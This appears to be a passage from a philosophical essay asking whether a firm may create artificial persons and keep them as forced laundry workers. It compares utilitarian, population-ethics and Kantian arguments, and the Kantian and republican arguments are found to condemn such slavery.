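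Engineering the workers does almost nothing to prevent cruelty by owners, because it doesn't change the owners. Hare's prediction about Juba was about how masters would behave. An overseer with a quota, a bad temper and nobody to answer to is as dangerous to an artificial worker as to anyone else. The worker's engineered tolerance may even put her in more danger. If she barely notices heat, she will be slow to report a burn, and her employer will find it easy to believe that she doesn't mind the next increase in the quota. Petersen defends a great deal in this area, but rules out designing people to lead predictably miserable lives or to crave tasks that are dangerous for them.

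Talent goes to waste for as long as the workers are persons. Somebody who can reason and plan might have been a good nurse or an inventor of better washing machines, and nobody will find out while she is folding sheets behind a locked door. Adam Smith thought that slave labour also wastes effort. A person who can acquire no property has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. He did admit that West Indian sugar plantations, which used slaves, made larger profits than any other farming he knew of. Engineers could fit the workers with a strong work ethic, which would weaken Smith's point about effort. It would do nothing to put the right person in the right job. (Whether folding sheets gives her only a lower kind of pleasure is a further question, and it matters more when she enjoys it.)

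The remaining risk is revolt. In eighteenth-century Jamaica, enslaved people rioted or rebelled about every five years. Workers who tolerate the laundry would rebel less often, so the firm could spend less on guards. Some risk would remain, however, and it may take a worse form. Enslaved people in Jamaica differed in origin, language and temperament, whereas a thousand workers made from one design might all lose patience in the same week.

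Several of these harms therefore remain, and they come mostly from the owner's power over the worker. That power is of very little use in the cases where it is harmless. If the workers don't mind the laundry, most will stay when the firm unlocks the doors and offers a decent wage, so locking them in was unnecessary. If many would leave, the firm is confining people who mind being there. DanielLC reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. An inspector has no simple way to tell whether slaves are badly off, because some might accept longer hours for better housing and others the reverse, so it is better to make them employees and let them choose.

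### Servants as immigrants

Manufactured workers might still bring a net benefit if they served willingly and their employers treated them decently. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that the criminal law should generally permit people to build artificial servants, even though doing so may well be immoral. In earlier work, he used the economics of immigration as a model to sketch how such servants could do more good than harm.

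The servants enter the economy much as immigrants do, ready to take work that residents avoid. Employers normally have to pay extra to fill dangerous jobs because people are reluctant to do them. Artificial servants wouldn't be reluctant, so they would cost less, as they would have to for anyone to invest in them. Chomanski adds that many countries deny immigrants the vote and public assistance, so denying these to the servants need not seem especially unfair. If the economists who favour immigration are right, society as a whole gains. Chomanski doesn't claim to know that they are right. He needs only the possibility, because he wants to show that making servants could still be wrong even if it benefited the economy.

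*An Ode to Low-Skilled Workers*, an economist's blog post, illustrates how residents might benefit. Cashiers in Japanese 7-Eleven shops are extremely competent, and the post describes the job as a waste of their abilities. It predicts that the native cashiers would become store managers almost overnight if Japan admitted a hundred million low-skilled immigrants. Similarly, the staff of an ordinary laundry might become supervisors when the artificial workers arrived.

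Resident workers might also lose their jobs, and the standard textbook model suggests why a utilitarian should care who gains and who loses. Suppose newcomers make up a tenth of the workforce, wages account for 70 per cent of national income, and a 10 per cent rise in the number of workers lowers wages by 3 per cent. Resident workers then lose about 1.9 per cent of national income and owners of capital gain about 2 per cent, so residents as a whole gain about 0.1 per cent. If the owners are much richer than the workers, total welfare among the residents could fall even though their total income rises. A government could tax the owners to compensate the workers, but the workers would still be worse off unless it actually did so.

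The model also leaves out the immigrants, who usually gain most from moving. They choose to come, and they earn far more than they did at home. Artificial servants would not have left a poorer life behind, so they have no obvious equivalent gain, although they might enjoy their work and their wages. Forced labourers would have neither the enjoyment nor the wages. In the textbook example, about 7 per cent of national income goes to the newcomers as pay. If the newcomers were slaves, their owners would keep most of that money, and the owners' enormous profit would be largely the workers' loss. Chomanski's scenario is decent evidence that an economy with willing artificial servants could be better off on the whole, but it does not support forcing them to stay.

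The comparison needs care for another reason. According to Econlib, the economist George Borjas's favourite remark about immigration comes from the writer Max Frisch: "We wanted workers, but we got people instead." Borjas meant that immigrants affect a country's culture, politics and budget as well as its output. A country that admits a million artificial persons and denies them the vote will have a million residents whose interests no politician needs to consider. A utilitarian should count this continuing risk to their welfare.

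### Does mastery make people callous?

Hare expected slavery to corrupt the masters. A related argument is that using artificial servants would harden people towards everyone else. Kant made an earlier version of this argument about animals. He thought that a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer serve him fails in no duty to the dog, but still acts inhumanly, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. David Levy has similarly argued for treating robots well because treating them badly would teach people that they may treat humans the same way. A utilitarian can use this reasoning without accepting Kant's view of dogs, by counting the dog's pain directly as well as the harm to the man's future victims.

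Petersen replies that the argument usually concerns machines that nobody can wrong, whereas artificial persons deserve good treatment for their own sake. If they want to do laundry, treating them well could include letting them do it. Shooting a dog is cruel, but throwing a stick for a retriever is closer to a favour. Living with eager servants might still lead us to expect the same eagerness from everybody, but Petersen thinks people can usually tell the difference, just as we don't conclude that everyone likes haggis because some people do. He would introduce the servants cautiously, with a strong education programme, and he hopes that children who grew up with them would learn how many different things a person can value. He also says that if hard work is good for us in itself, we should already be washing our clothes by hand in a stream.

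These replies are good as long as the servants are willing, but they are weaker when the servants are human-like, as Petersen's earlier discussion suggests. There he pointed out that a laundry robot might look like a big laundry bin, so people would be unlikely to generalise from it to their neighbours. Engineered humans would look very much like other people, and Petersen granted that getting used to their service might incline us to expect servility from others.

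The replies hardly apply to forced labour. Every day the overseer in the locked laundry refuses to let a worker with a human face and voice leave, so he isn't seeing people do what they want. One witness of slavery in Jamaica recalled gradually becoming so used to it that he thought no more of seeing a Black man beheaded than of seeing a butcher kill a calf. His recollection fits Hare's prediction, but a single case doesn't prove a general law, and it is hard to separate what slavery did to him from what he had learned before he arrived. Education wouldn't help much either, because the overseer would be learning the opposite lesson in the laundry for twelve hours a day.

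### A verdict that depends on the facts

A utilitarian therefore has many objections to the firm, but they all depend on the consequences. Many people think this is the wrong kind of reason. John Rawls objected in 1958 that utilitarians count the slaveholder's gains in favour of slavery and then rely on the slave's losses to outweigh them, when those gains should not count at all. Kant's theory avoids this problem, since slavery would treat a rational being as a thing even if every slave were very happy. Under utilitarianism, the ability to feel happiness and unhappiness guarantees only that a being's feelings count towards the total.

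A utilitarian may reply that slavery by its nature always produces more unhappiness than happiness. Its wrongness would still depend on its effects, but those effects would always be bad enough to make it wrong. This is plausible for human beings as we know them, partly because it hurts to know that others regard you as property. It is less plausible for artificial slaves, because a designer could presumably try to make them indifferent to being property.

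Another reply is that utilitarians can believe in rights. If a society does best with a strict rule against owning people, then people should have a legal and moral right not to be owned, and judges should enforce it without weighing the economic effects. One participant in the online discussion thinks that spreading simple rules of this sort is the utilitarian thing to do. This reply faces a familiar difficulty when breaking the rule would clearly be better. Someone who still keeps the rule seems to care more about it than about the welfare it was supposed to serve, but someone who breaks it no longer treats it as a right. Hare's two-level theory makes the difficulty less serious, because a person with a properly trained conscience will rarely believe that she is facing an exception, and will usually be mistaken when she does.

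A utilitarian who stands to profit from forced labour has particular reason to doubt her own assessment. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, uses the abolition of slavery as a case study in how people improve their moral principles, and argues that they are more likely to correct systematic biases when everyone affected can take part. Slaves generally cannot take part. Petersen similarly recommends a wide margin for error in judging artificial servants, because decent intellects once thought they had good reasons for human slavery, and anyone able to build such servants would have a great incentive to justify using them.

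An owner's estimate that his system of slavery increases welfare is very weak evidence that it does. Suppose that one system in a hundred would increase welfare, that owners of beneficial systems call them beneficial 99 per cent of the time, and that owners of harmful systems do so 90 per cent of the time. When an owner says his system is beneficial, the chance that he is right rises from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever owners would say much the same thing in either case, even if the firm's accountants are sincere.

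This is a good reason to distrust the firm, but it doesn't show that no system of slavery could be beneficial. A determined critic will stipulate that the estimate is correct. A utilitarian can then accept the conclusion, as Hare did. She may say that our resistance is a prejudice, which people naturally form when they have only heard of miserable slaves, and that anyone who objects to an arrangement that does more good than any alternative should explain what is bad about it. Critics usually answer with another case, such as Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Most readers feel that something is badly wrong in Omelas, even after someone has explained how happy the city is.

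The child in the cellar is a harder case for the utilitarian than Juba, because the Jubans at least do better than their free neighbours. Even in Juba, she accepts slavery only while ending it would make things worse, and a benevolent elite that took the calculation seriously would spend part of the plantations' income on making abolition affordable.

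## Does the worker's own life count as a benefit?

The slaves on Hare's island already exist, as did the laundry workers when the owners were deciding whether to unlock the doors. Suppose instead that the firm has not yet created any workers and must decide whether to do so. If a worker would be on balance glad to be alive, the firm may claim her life as a benefit, since the world would otherwise contain one fewer life worth living.

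Epoché Magazine's case of the thousand servants includes only the benefits to people other than the servants. A utilitarian also has to count the servants' own lives, and can do so in more than one way.

### Four ways to count a new life

Greaves's *Population axiology* compares the main theories about how to rank outcomes with different numbers of people. On the scale of lifetime welfare used here, any life above zero is worth living.

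On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. On the average view, it is the one with the most welfare per person. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so adding a life worth living improves the world only if its welfare exceeds that amount. Person-affecting views start from the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. The simplest version counts only the people who will exist whichever option we choose. Jan Narveson expressed the attitude behind such views in 1973, when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

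In a hypothetical community of 100 people, each with a welfare of 50, a firm can create artificial humans to work. In option A, it creates nobody. In option B, it creates 100 slaves whose lives are modestly worth living, and their labour raises everyone else's welfare to 60. In option C, it creates 100 workers and employs them as free people. They are much better off than the slaves in B, but the rest of the community gains less. In option D, it creates slaves who are miserable.

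| Option | Workers | Existing people | Total | Average | Total with a critical level of 25 | Existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no workers | none | 100 at 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| B: slaves with lives worth living | 100 at 10 | 100 at 60 | 7,000 | 35 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| C: free workers | 100 at 40 | 100 at 52 | 9,200 | 46 | 4,200 | 5,200 |
| D: miserable slaves | 100 at −5 | 100 at 60 | 5,500 | 27.5 | 500 | 6,000 |

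C ranks first on the total view, followed by B, D and A. On the average view, the order is A, C, B, D. With a critical level of 25, it is C, A, B, D. If only existing people count, B and D tie for first, and free workers come third.

On the total view, then, the firm should make free workers. If nobody will pay to make them, the next best option is to make slaves, and even making miserable slaves is better than making no one. B is 2,000 better than A because the owners gain 1,000 and the slaves' own lives add 1,000 in welfare. In D, the slaves' lives count as a loss of 500, but the owners' gain of 1,000 outweighs it.

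The firm therefore needs to claim only that a poor life does not count against B. Even if the slaves' lives counted for nothing either way, B would still beat A by 1,000, so the firm doesn't need to say that it benefited the slaves.

### Making workers and then freeing them

B's lead over A helps the firm less than it seems to, because once the workers are out of the tanks, A is no longer possible and all four views rank C above B. Even on the view that left the workers out, they now count, because they exist whatever the firm does next.

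A version of this point came up in Parliament in 1883, in a debate on pigeon-shooting. Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a "blue rock" pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider a blue rock that already existed, not one that did not yet exist. Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animals, retells the exchange in *A Metaphysic of the Larder*. *The argument from existence, blood-sports, and 'sport-slaves'* makes a similar reply about people bred to be shot for sport.

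Heikkinen (2025) notes in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* that Salt called arguments like Maxwell's "the plea of the slave-breeder". A farmer can breed no animals, breed them and confine them, or breed them and let them roam. A caged animal can complain that the farmer did not choose the third option, and it makes no difference that the animal would not have existed under the first. The laundry worker can say the same about C.

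A consistent utilitarian maker would therefore not keep her workers enslaved. She might intend to before they are made, but once they exist she will see that she can do 2,200 units of good by freeing them. An investor who foresees this may refuse to pay for their creation, since free workers expect wages and may work for someone else. The result would be A, which the total view ranks last.

She could try to secure B by selling the workers in advance to a buyer who will never free them, for instance. On the total view that would be an improvement on A, but she would be acting now to prevent what she knows will later be the right thing to do. On these numbers, finding the money for C seems better. The existing people together gain 200 from having free workers, so the customers could compensate the investors for any loss and still come out ahead.

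The argument for freeing the workers is weaker when the firm makes them in batches. Suppose that freeing this batch would deter investors from funding two later batches of slaves, each of which would have added 2,000 to total welfare. On the total view, freeing the workers would then lose 4,000 to gain 2,200, which is a reason to keep them enslaved. But half of that 4,000 is the welfare of slaves who would never exist. Someone who thinks that nobody misses out by not being created will ignore that half and count a loss of only 2,000, so freeing the present workers comes out slightly ahead.

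Customers may feel they are in a better position than the firm. Abelard Podgorski defends meat-eaters by arguing that a shopper, unlike a farmer, cannot let the animals roam. Her purchase only affects whether future animals exist, and they have no complaint against her if their lives will be worth living. He grants for the sake of argument that animals have the same moral status as humans, so his defence ought to cover someone who sends her sheets to the laundry. She can't unlock the doors, and perhaps her order only leads the firm to grow another worker.

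Heikkinen's reply about milk applies well to the laundry. A dairy cow lives long enough to be affected by demand for milk, so people who buy it cause farmers to make existing cows pregnant again. A laundry worker presumably lives for decades, so most orders for clean sheets will lengthen the working day of someone who already exists. Heikkinen also points out that even where Podgorski's defence works, it is compatible with a duty to stop the producers. Someone might be permitted to buy a sausage roll and still be obliged to vote for a ban on slaughter.

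### Adding a contented launderer

Petersen imagines a willing servant who enjoys laundry and is free to quit. A common objection is that her life is poorer than one of art or philosophy. Petersen accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what the firm would have done instead. If it makes a launderer instead of a sculptor, it has chosen the lesser of two lives, and he allows that this may be wrong. But the Person-o-Matic has a button for each, and pressing one does not prevent anyone from pressing the other. If the machine builds her DNA from scratch, there is no embryo that would otherwise have grown into a sculptor. The choice is then between creating the launderer and not creating her.

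It is hard to argue that adding her makes the world worse. Petersen compares her with a dolphin, whose pleasures are simpler than hers. If her birth were a loss because her pleasures are modest, the world would get a little worse whenever a dolphin was born. A rule against adding worthwhile but less than ideal lives would also require us to prevent animal births wherever we could. It would allow people to have children only if they could expect those children to have the very best lives. And if the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than ours, human beings would have to stop reproducing.

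This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a modest life is bad because it is modest. It is a much weaker defence of the firm, because it assumes that everything else is equal. Petersen's launderer already has the life she wants, whereas a slave in B has a welfare of 10 when the firm could have given the same woman 40. The firm also locks her in, which is more than adding her to the world. And the argument concerns whether the world is worse for containing her, which is only part of what people mean when they ask whether it is wrong to make someone for a job.

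### The repugnant conclusion

Petersen admits that his argument is uncomfortably close to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this directly, because enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total. Henry Sidgwick had noticed the implication in 1874, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*.

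The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out steps that lead to the same conclusion without assuming the total view. We start with 100 people at welfare level 50, then add 100 contented launderers at 10 without affecting anyone else. If Petersen is right, the world is no worse. The average is now 30. A world with all 200 people at 31 seems better, since it has more welfare, a higher average and no inequality. So 200 people at 31 are better than 100 people at 50. If we then add 200 people at 1 and level everyone at slightly above the new average, we get 400 people at 17. Another round gives 800 people at 10. Repeating this eventually produces an enormous population whose lives are hardly worth living, though each step looked like an improvement or at least no loss.

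Petersen calls the first step, adding the launderers, the most controversial claim in the argument. He offers no solution to the puzzle, which he says stumped Parfit too.

The conclusion is worse when the extra people are slaves. The total in option C is 9,200. If the owners stayed at 60 and the firm made 321 slaves at 10, the total would be 9,210, so the total view ranks 321 slaves above 100 free workers. Its defenders can rightly say that 321 free workers would be better still, but slaves are cheaper to house, and a firm with a fixed budget could probably make more of them. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, think that biases distort our reaction to the repugnant conclusion and that we should learn to accept it. They may be right about very large populations, but most people can picture 321 slaves quite well, so bias seems a less likely explanation of our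 reluctance to prefer that outcome.

The total view also makes workers replaceable. If the firm painlessly kills a worker who has twenty good years left and grows another who will have twenty equally good years, the total stays the same. Peter Singer accepts this sort of reasoning for animals that have no conception of themselves as existing over time, but not for persons, who can want to go on living. A pure total view gives no special protection to that desire, although it would count the fear that such a policy would cause among the workers.

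### Averages and thresholds

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion and ranks A above both kinds of slavery. But it also ranks A above C, which implies that it is wrong to create free workers who are glad to be alive and whose arrival benefits everyone else.

The average view also implies the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good ones. Suppose the existing 100 people stay at 50. Adding 100 contented launderers at 10 lowers the average to 30, whereas adding ten miserable slaves at −5 lowers it only to 45, so the firm should make the slaves. If everyone already alive were at −20, making slaves at −5 would even count as an improvement, because it would raise the average. Variable-value theories resemble the total view when few people exist and the average view when many do. They can avoid the repugnant conclusion, but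 Greaves shows that the standard version also implies the sadistic one.

A critical level of 25 gives the order in the table that many people will find most attractive, with free workers first and no workers ahead of slaves. But if the level is below 20, B overtakes A, and if it is below 5, D also overtakes A. We would need a better reason for choosing 25 than that it gives the right answer about slavery.

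The level also means that some lives make the world worse even though they are good for the people who live them. A launderer at 10 counts as a loss of 15 and a slave at −5 as a loss of 30, so creating 100 such launderers is worse than creating ten such slaves. The sadistic conclusion returns, and raising the level makes it more severe. Lowering the level brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, since a huge population just above the level can outweigh a smaller one whose members have excellent lives. Parfit (2016) calls this a weaker form of the conclusion. It may be easy to accept if lives just above the level are fairly good, but that requires a high level.

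### Counting only people who will exist anyway

The simplest person-affecting view ties B with D, which is a serious objection to it. Under this view, the workers' welfare does not count because they do not exist in A, so it makes no difference whether they are happy or suffer all their lives.

Greaves raises a further problem, which the table illustrates. If the firm has already signed a contract to make the workers, A is impossible. The workers will exist in any case, so their welfare counts, and C is better than B by 2,200. If the firm can still cancel the contract, their welfare doesn't count, and B is better than C by 800. It is hard to believe that slavery becomes better than freedom just because the firm could make nobody.

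John Broome showed that if adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, this cannot be because the two outcomes are equally good. If they were, adding a worker with a wellbeing of 10 would be exactly as good as adding nobody, and so would adding the same worker with a wellbeing of 40. Her life at 10 would then be as good as her life at 40.

A more promising version adds up how far each person who exists falls short of the best she could have had. Assume that the same 100 workers would exist in B, C and D. In B each worker is 30 below what she would have had in C, so the total harm is 3,000. In C the workers lose nothing and the existing people are each 8 below their best, so the total is 800. In A the existing people are each 10 below their best, so the total is 1,000. Creating free workers (C) is therefore best, and creating no workers (A) is better than creating slaves (B).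 But if we remove C, the harm in B falls to zero and B becomes better than A.

Greaves counts this dependence on other options as a defect. It is not obviously one in the case of slavery, since the slave's complaint is that she could have been free. But it gives a firm an incentive to make freedom impossible, because workers designed so that they could not survive outside the dormitory could not complain about being kept there.

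Heikkinen describes a case of this kind, in which we breed children whose diseases cause them considerable pain, kill them at seven, and use their kidneys to save other people. We look after them as well as anyone could, and their lives are worth living. No better life was possible for them, so on a person-affecting view we do them no wrong. We might even have to breed them, because the patients who needed kidneys could complain if we refused. Heikkinen finds this absurd, and it is difficult to disagree.

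Petersen considers whether engineering servants could still be wrong on a person-affecting view because of its effects on others. Parents, for example, might be worse off if their child turned out differently from what they had hoped. This explanation would fail for a worker made in a tank, who has no parents. The nonidentity problem is whether creating the worker could wrong the worker herself, as creating a child seems to in Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who contract to have a child as a slave.

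### Happy lives and miserable ones

Most people would not treat B and D alike. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, calls the common view the asymmetry, which holds that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. On this view, the firm cannot defend B as a benefit to the slaves, but their misery counts fully against D.

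The two halves of the asymmetry are hard to reconcile. If a newly made worker faced nothing but agony, we would have a reason to end her life at once, which suggests a reason not to create her. But if she had a good life ahead of her and fell ill on her first day, we would have a reason to save her, which by the same logic suggests a reason to create her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out Melinda Roberts's reply that a loss matters morally only if the person exists in the world where she bears it. A miserable person's loss meets this condition, but the loss to a happy person who is never created does not. This makes the asymmetry consistent, though someone who doubts it may feel that the reply restates it.

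The asymmetry is also a weaker objection to slavery than one might expect. If miserable lives count in full and happy ones not at all, option B scores 6,000, D 5,500, C 5,200 and A 5,000. Both kinds of slavery (B and D) score higher than free workers (C), because the difference between a welfare of 10 and a welfare of 40 is ignored. C overtakes B once the welfare in new lives worth living counts for a little over a quarter of its full value. In this example, freedom is better than slavery only if the workers' lives count as a benefit, even though counting them may seem to favor the firm.

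McMahan's own view is a weaker asymmetry of roughly this kind. He thinks there is some reason to create a person who would be well off, and that it is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. The reason not to create suffering is stronger than either, and nearly as strong as the reason not to inflict the same suffering on an existing person. This ordering could explain what is wrong with D. The owners gain 1,000 and the slaves' lives contain a net loss of 500, so D is worse than A if we give that loss more than twice the weight of the owners' gain. (McMahan sets aside cases where the maker could have created the same person without the harm. In those cases, the firm's position is presumably worse.)

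McMahan's view may count against B too. A slave's welfare of 10 might consist of 50 units of good and 40 of bad. If bad counts double, the firm has a reason not to make her, even though she will be glad to be alive. McMahan recognizes that this could lead to the sadistic conclusion again. If there is a reason not to make one such person, there is a stronger reason not to make a hundred, and for some number it will be stronger than the reason not to make a single person whose life is not worth living. He says there are arguments that his view avoids this conclusion, and he thinks the view is the most plausible one available despite its problems.

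There may be no view without such problems. Several philosophers have proved impossibility theorems, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a few conditions that nearly everyone finds compelling, such as avoiding the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. Greaves warns that rejecting utilitarianism does not avoid the difficulty. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved similar results about which outcome we ought to choose, without assuming that any outcome is better than another. Someone who thinks enslaving the workers would be wrong, however much welfare it produced, still has to decide how many free ones it would be right to make.

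## Why does Kant's ethics forbid forced labour?

Kant's Formula of Humanity gives a reason why enslaving the workers would be wrong, however much welfare it produced. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Several of these words have technical meanings, and the firm could look for a loophole in each.

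### What the formula protects

Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends, choose means to them and combine those ends into a whole, which is happiness. A worker in the laundry uses this capacity when she decides to learn to read, swaps her bread for an old newspaper, and gives up an hour's singing each evening to practise.

An end is usually something we want to bring about, such as a pile of clean sheets, and it matters because somebody wants it. But a rational being is an end in itself. She matters whether or not anybody wants her, and her existence limits what other people may do to pursue their own ends. Kant argues that each of us necessarily thinks of our own existence this way, and that every other rational being does so on the same rational ground. One objection is that I might value my own existence without having to value yours. Kant admits that he is only postulating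 the shared ground here, and promises to give reasons for it in the last part of the book.

Kant calls persons ends in themselves because they are rational, and he says explicitly that this holds for every rational being. A lawyer for the firm might object that Kant introduces persons while discussing beings "whose existence rests not on our will but on nature", whereas the laundry workers exist because the firm chose to make them. But Kant seems to be distinguishing persons and animals from the goals we happen to adopt.

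Kant explains the standing of persons by contrasting dignity with price. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. According to Kant, skill and diligence at work have a market price, whereas keeping promises and being kind on principle have an inner worth. A worker's speed at folding sheets therefore has a price, and an employer may pay it or hire somebody faster. But the worker herself has no price, so a firm that scraps her when she is worn out and grows another with the same output treats her as replaceable when she is not.

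Kant attributes dignity to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality", and the capacity for morality may be narrower than the capacity to set ends. The difference matters little here, because a worker who loses a night's sleep to keep a promise has both.

### Agreement and force

The word "merely" allows exchanges like those between a shopkeeper and her customers, which either side could have refused. Kant wanted hired servants to have the same choice. Kleingeld (2019) notes in *On Dealing with Kant's Sexism and Racism* that Kant told his students a servant under contract must also be an end, and added, "He must also want it."

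Kant's main example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. In Thomas Abbott's translation, Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him". The lender has agreed to a loan, but the borrower is taking the money for good, which the lender has not agreed to. Kant adds that the point is even clearer when someone attacks another person's freedom or property. Forced labour is an attack on freedom, so it is close to a central case of what Kant meant by using someone merely as a means.

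Onora O'Neill has developed the remark about assent into a general test. She holds that people can consent to something only if they could stop or change it by refusing, a view Fahmy (2022) examines in *Never Merely as a Means*. Deception removes this power by hiding what is happening, and coercion removes it by making refusal useless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Christine Korsgaard similarly holds that someone cannot share your end if your way of acting prevents her from choosing whether to contribute to it.

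The firm's maxim, meaning the principle it acts on, is "I will make persons and compel them to work for me." Suppose a manager asks a worker to fold sheets and, if she refuses, locks the door and withholds her supper until she folds them. He will use her whatever she says, so even a sincere yes gives her no control over what happens to her. The same is true of every worker under this maxim, because compelling people means going ahead whether or not they agree. The firm could pass O'Neill's test by making persons and offering them work, but that would be a different maxim.

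The worker may share some of the firm's ends, such as getting clean linen to the hospital by Friday. But if she is trying to leave by noon, she cannot rationally share the end of keeping her at the ironing press until eight, because achieving either end would prevent the other.

The part of the maxim about making persons is harder to assess. Nobody can consent to being made, and if that were enough to show mere use, all parents would be guilty of it. What the test condemns is the plan to compel, and making the worker is a step in that plan, much as buying rope can be a step in a kidnapping. (Gregory Kavka proposed amending Kant's principle so that it would cover the creation of a person directly.)

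However, some simple cases are a problem for O'Neill's test as a general account of mere use. An unconscious jogger cannot refuse a stranger's attempt to restart his heart, and a suspect cannot avoid arrest by refusing it. Someone who escapes from two muggers by shoving one into the other does not need the first mugger's permission. Yet the stranger, the arresting officer and the person escaping do not seem to be acting wrongly.

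Kleingeld suggests that we use someone merely as a means unless we make the use conditional, as a matter of principle, on that person's actual consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects victims for dangerous medical experiments and finds that one of them is willing. The dictator still uses that victim merely as a means, because the dictator would have gone ahead without consent. For the same reason, a laundry worker kept behind a locked door is used merely as a means even if she enjoys folding sheets.

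Fahmy thinks the jogger is a problem for Kleingeld too. In her view, consent matters only where we owe a duty that consent could lift, such as the duty to leave other people's property alone. She proposes that we use someone merely as a means when, in using them, we violate any duty we owe them. This solves the jogger problem, but we then have to know our duties before we can tell whether we are using anyone merely as a means. Fahmy accepts this and derives the duties from the command to treat humanity always as an end.

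The disagreement is important for understanding Kant, but it does little to justify how the firm treats the worker. The stranger is trying to save the jogger's life, the police officer is enforcing a law that also applies to the officer, and the mugger started the fight. The worker, however, has done nothing to anybody, and the firm confines her for its own profit.

### Why a large gain does not change the answer

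The firm might accept that the worker has dignity and treat it as extremely valuable. Suppose her freedom is worth a million hours of other people's leisure. A scheme that gave an extra hour to each of a billion people could then justify enslaving 900 workers. A higher value would not rule out such schemes, since the firm would only need more beneficiaries. An infinite value would not help much either, because we could no longer say that enslaving two people was worse than enslaving one.

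Kant writes that dignity is so far above price that we cannot bring it "into computation or comparison" with price. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that it is therefore misleading to speak of the value of humanity, and better to speak of its status. On his account, a being with humanity belongs to the group over which our maxims must be able to hold as universal laws. The right to vote is an example of a status. Officials may not take away one citizen's vote to make a million others slightly happier with the result.

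Kantians regard the worker's dignity as a status that governs how we should treat persons once they exist. This status does not by itself give us a reason to make more persons, so Kantians do not share the enthusiasm of the total view's supporters for adding people. If dignity were a quantity of good, we would have a reason to make as many persons as possible.

Kant also cares about the welfare of the billion. He thinks we must make other people's ends our own as far as possible, since everyone naturally wants to be happy. But he calls this a wide duty, while the duty not to violate someone's freedom is strict. A Kantian can therefore believe that we ought to relieve people of drudgery, for example by building better washing machines, and still deny that anyone may do it by locking up persons.

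Many people find Kant's position too rigid when the stakes are high enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which we can save a million people from a nuclear attack only by using one person without giving her a chance to refuse. Some philosophers think we may do so, because other reasons can outweigh the strong reason we always have not to treat someone merely as a means. They may well be right, but that would still not justify forcing created humans to do laundry, or to work so that billions of people have more time for science and the arts. Those people would have pleasanter lives, but none of them would die without the forced labour.

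### The kind master

The owner of another laundry also owns its workers and could sell them at any time. He gives them Sundays off, a good doctor and rooms with a view. He has never struck anyone, and in nine years he has not refused a reasonable request.

Kant's political philosophy condemns keeping artificial humans as slave workers, even if their lives are pleasant. Lu-Adler (2025), in *Slavery and Kant's Doctrine of Right*, quotes Kant's claim that one right belongs to everyone by virtue of their humanity. This innate right is freedom, which he defines as independence from constraint by another person's choice, so far as this is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. He thinks it includes being one's own master and a kind of equality, in which others cannot bind us to more than we can bind them to in return. Slave workers have neither, because they depend on their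 owner's choices, even about when to get up, and no common law binds both sides equally.

Modern republican philosophers have reached a similar conclusion. Ober (2022), in *Human Flourishing, Servitude, and Why They Are Incompatible*, summarises Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner's view that a master dominates a servant even when he never interferes with her, because he always could. Even a kind master might change his mind at any moment, so the servant stays wary and restrains herself in anticipation of orders that may never come.

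A utilitarian can count this anxiety as a harm. But if the firm designed the workers not to worry, or if they trust the owner completely, most of the harm disappears for a utilitarian, apart from the risk that he will turn cruel. The republican objection remains, because the owner has as much power as before. Kant's version is stronger in one respect, because it gives each worker a right to her own independence, whereas Pettit treats freedom from domination as a good that the state should promote, which could in principle mean allowing some domination to prevent more.

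Free people are also subject to other people's power, since employers can dismiss them and governments can arrest them. But an employee can resign, and an employer who locks her in has broken a law that protects them both. The kind owner could give his workers the same protection only by freeing them.

On Kant's view, a worker cannot make her enslavement permissible by agreeing to it. If she signed a contract giving her employer her labour for life in return for housing and medical care, the contract would be void, because in becoming his property she would cease to be a person who could be bound by it. She can hire herself out for work of a definite kind and amount, but she also cannot agree to do whatever her employer wants for as long as he wants it. If he may use her powers as he pleases, he may use them until she dies or despairs, and so he in effect owns her.

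The argument about self-cancellation is less decisive than it looks. The owner might say that he doesn't need the worker to remain bound by a promise, only her permission to use force later, which she could give while still free. Robert Nozick thought that a free society would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. A Kantian can answer that her permission is worthless once she tries to withdraw it, because only force then keeps her there.

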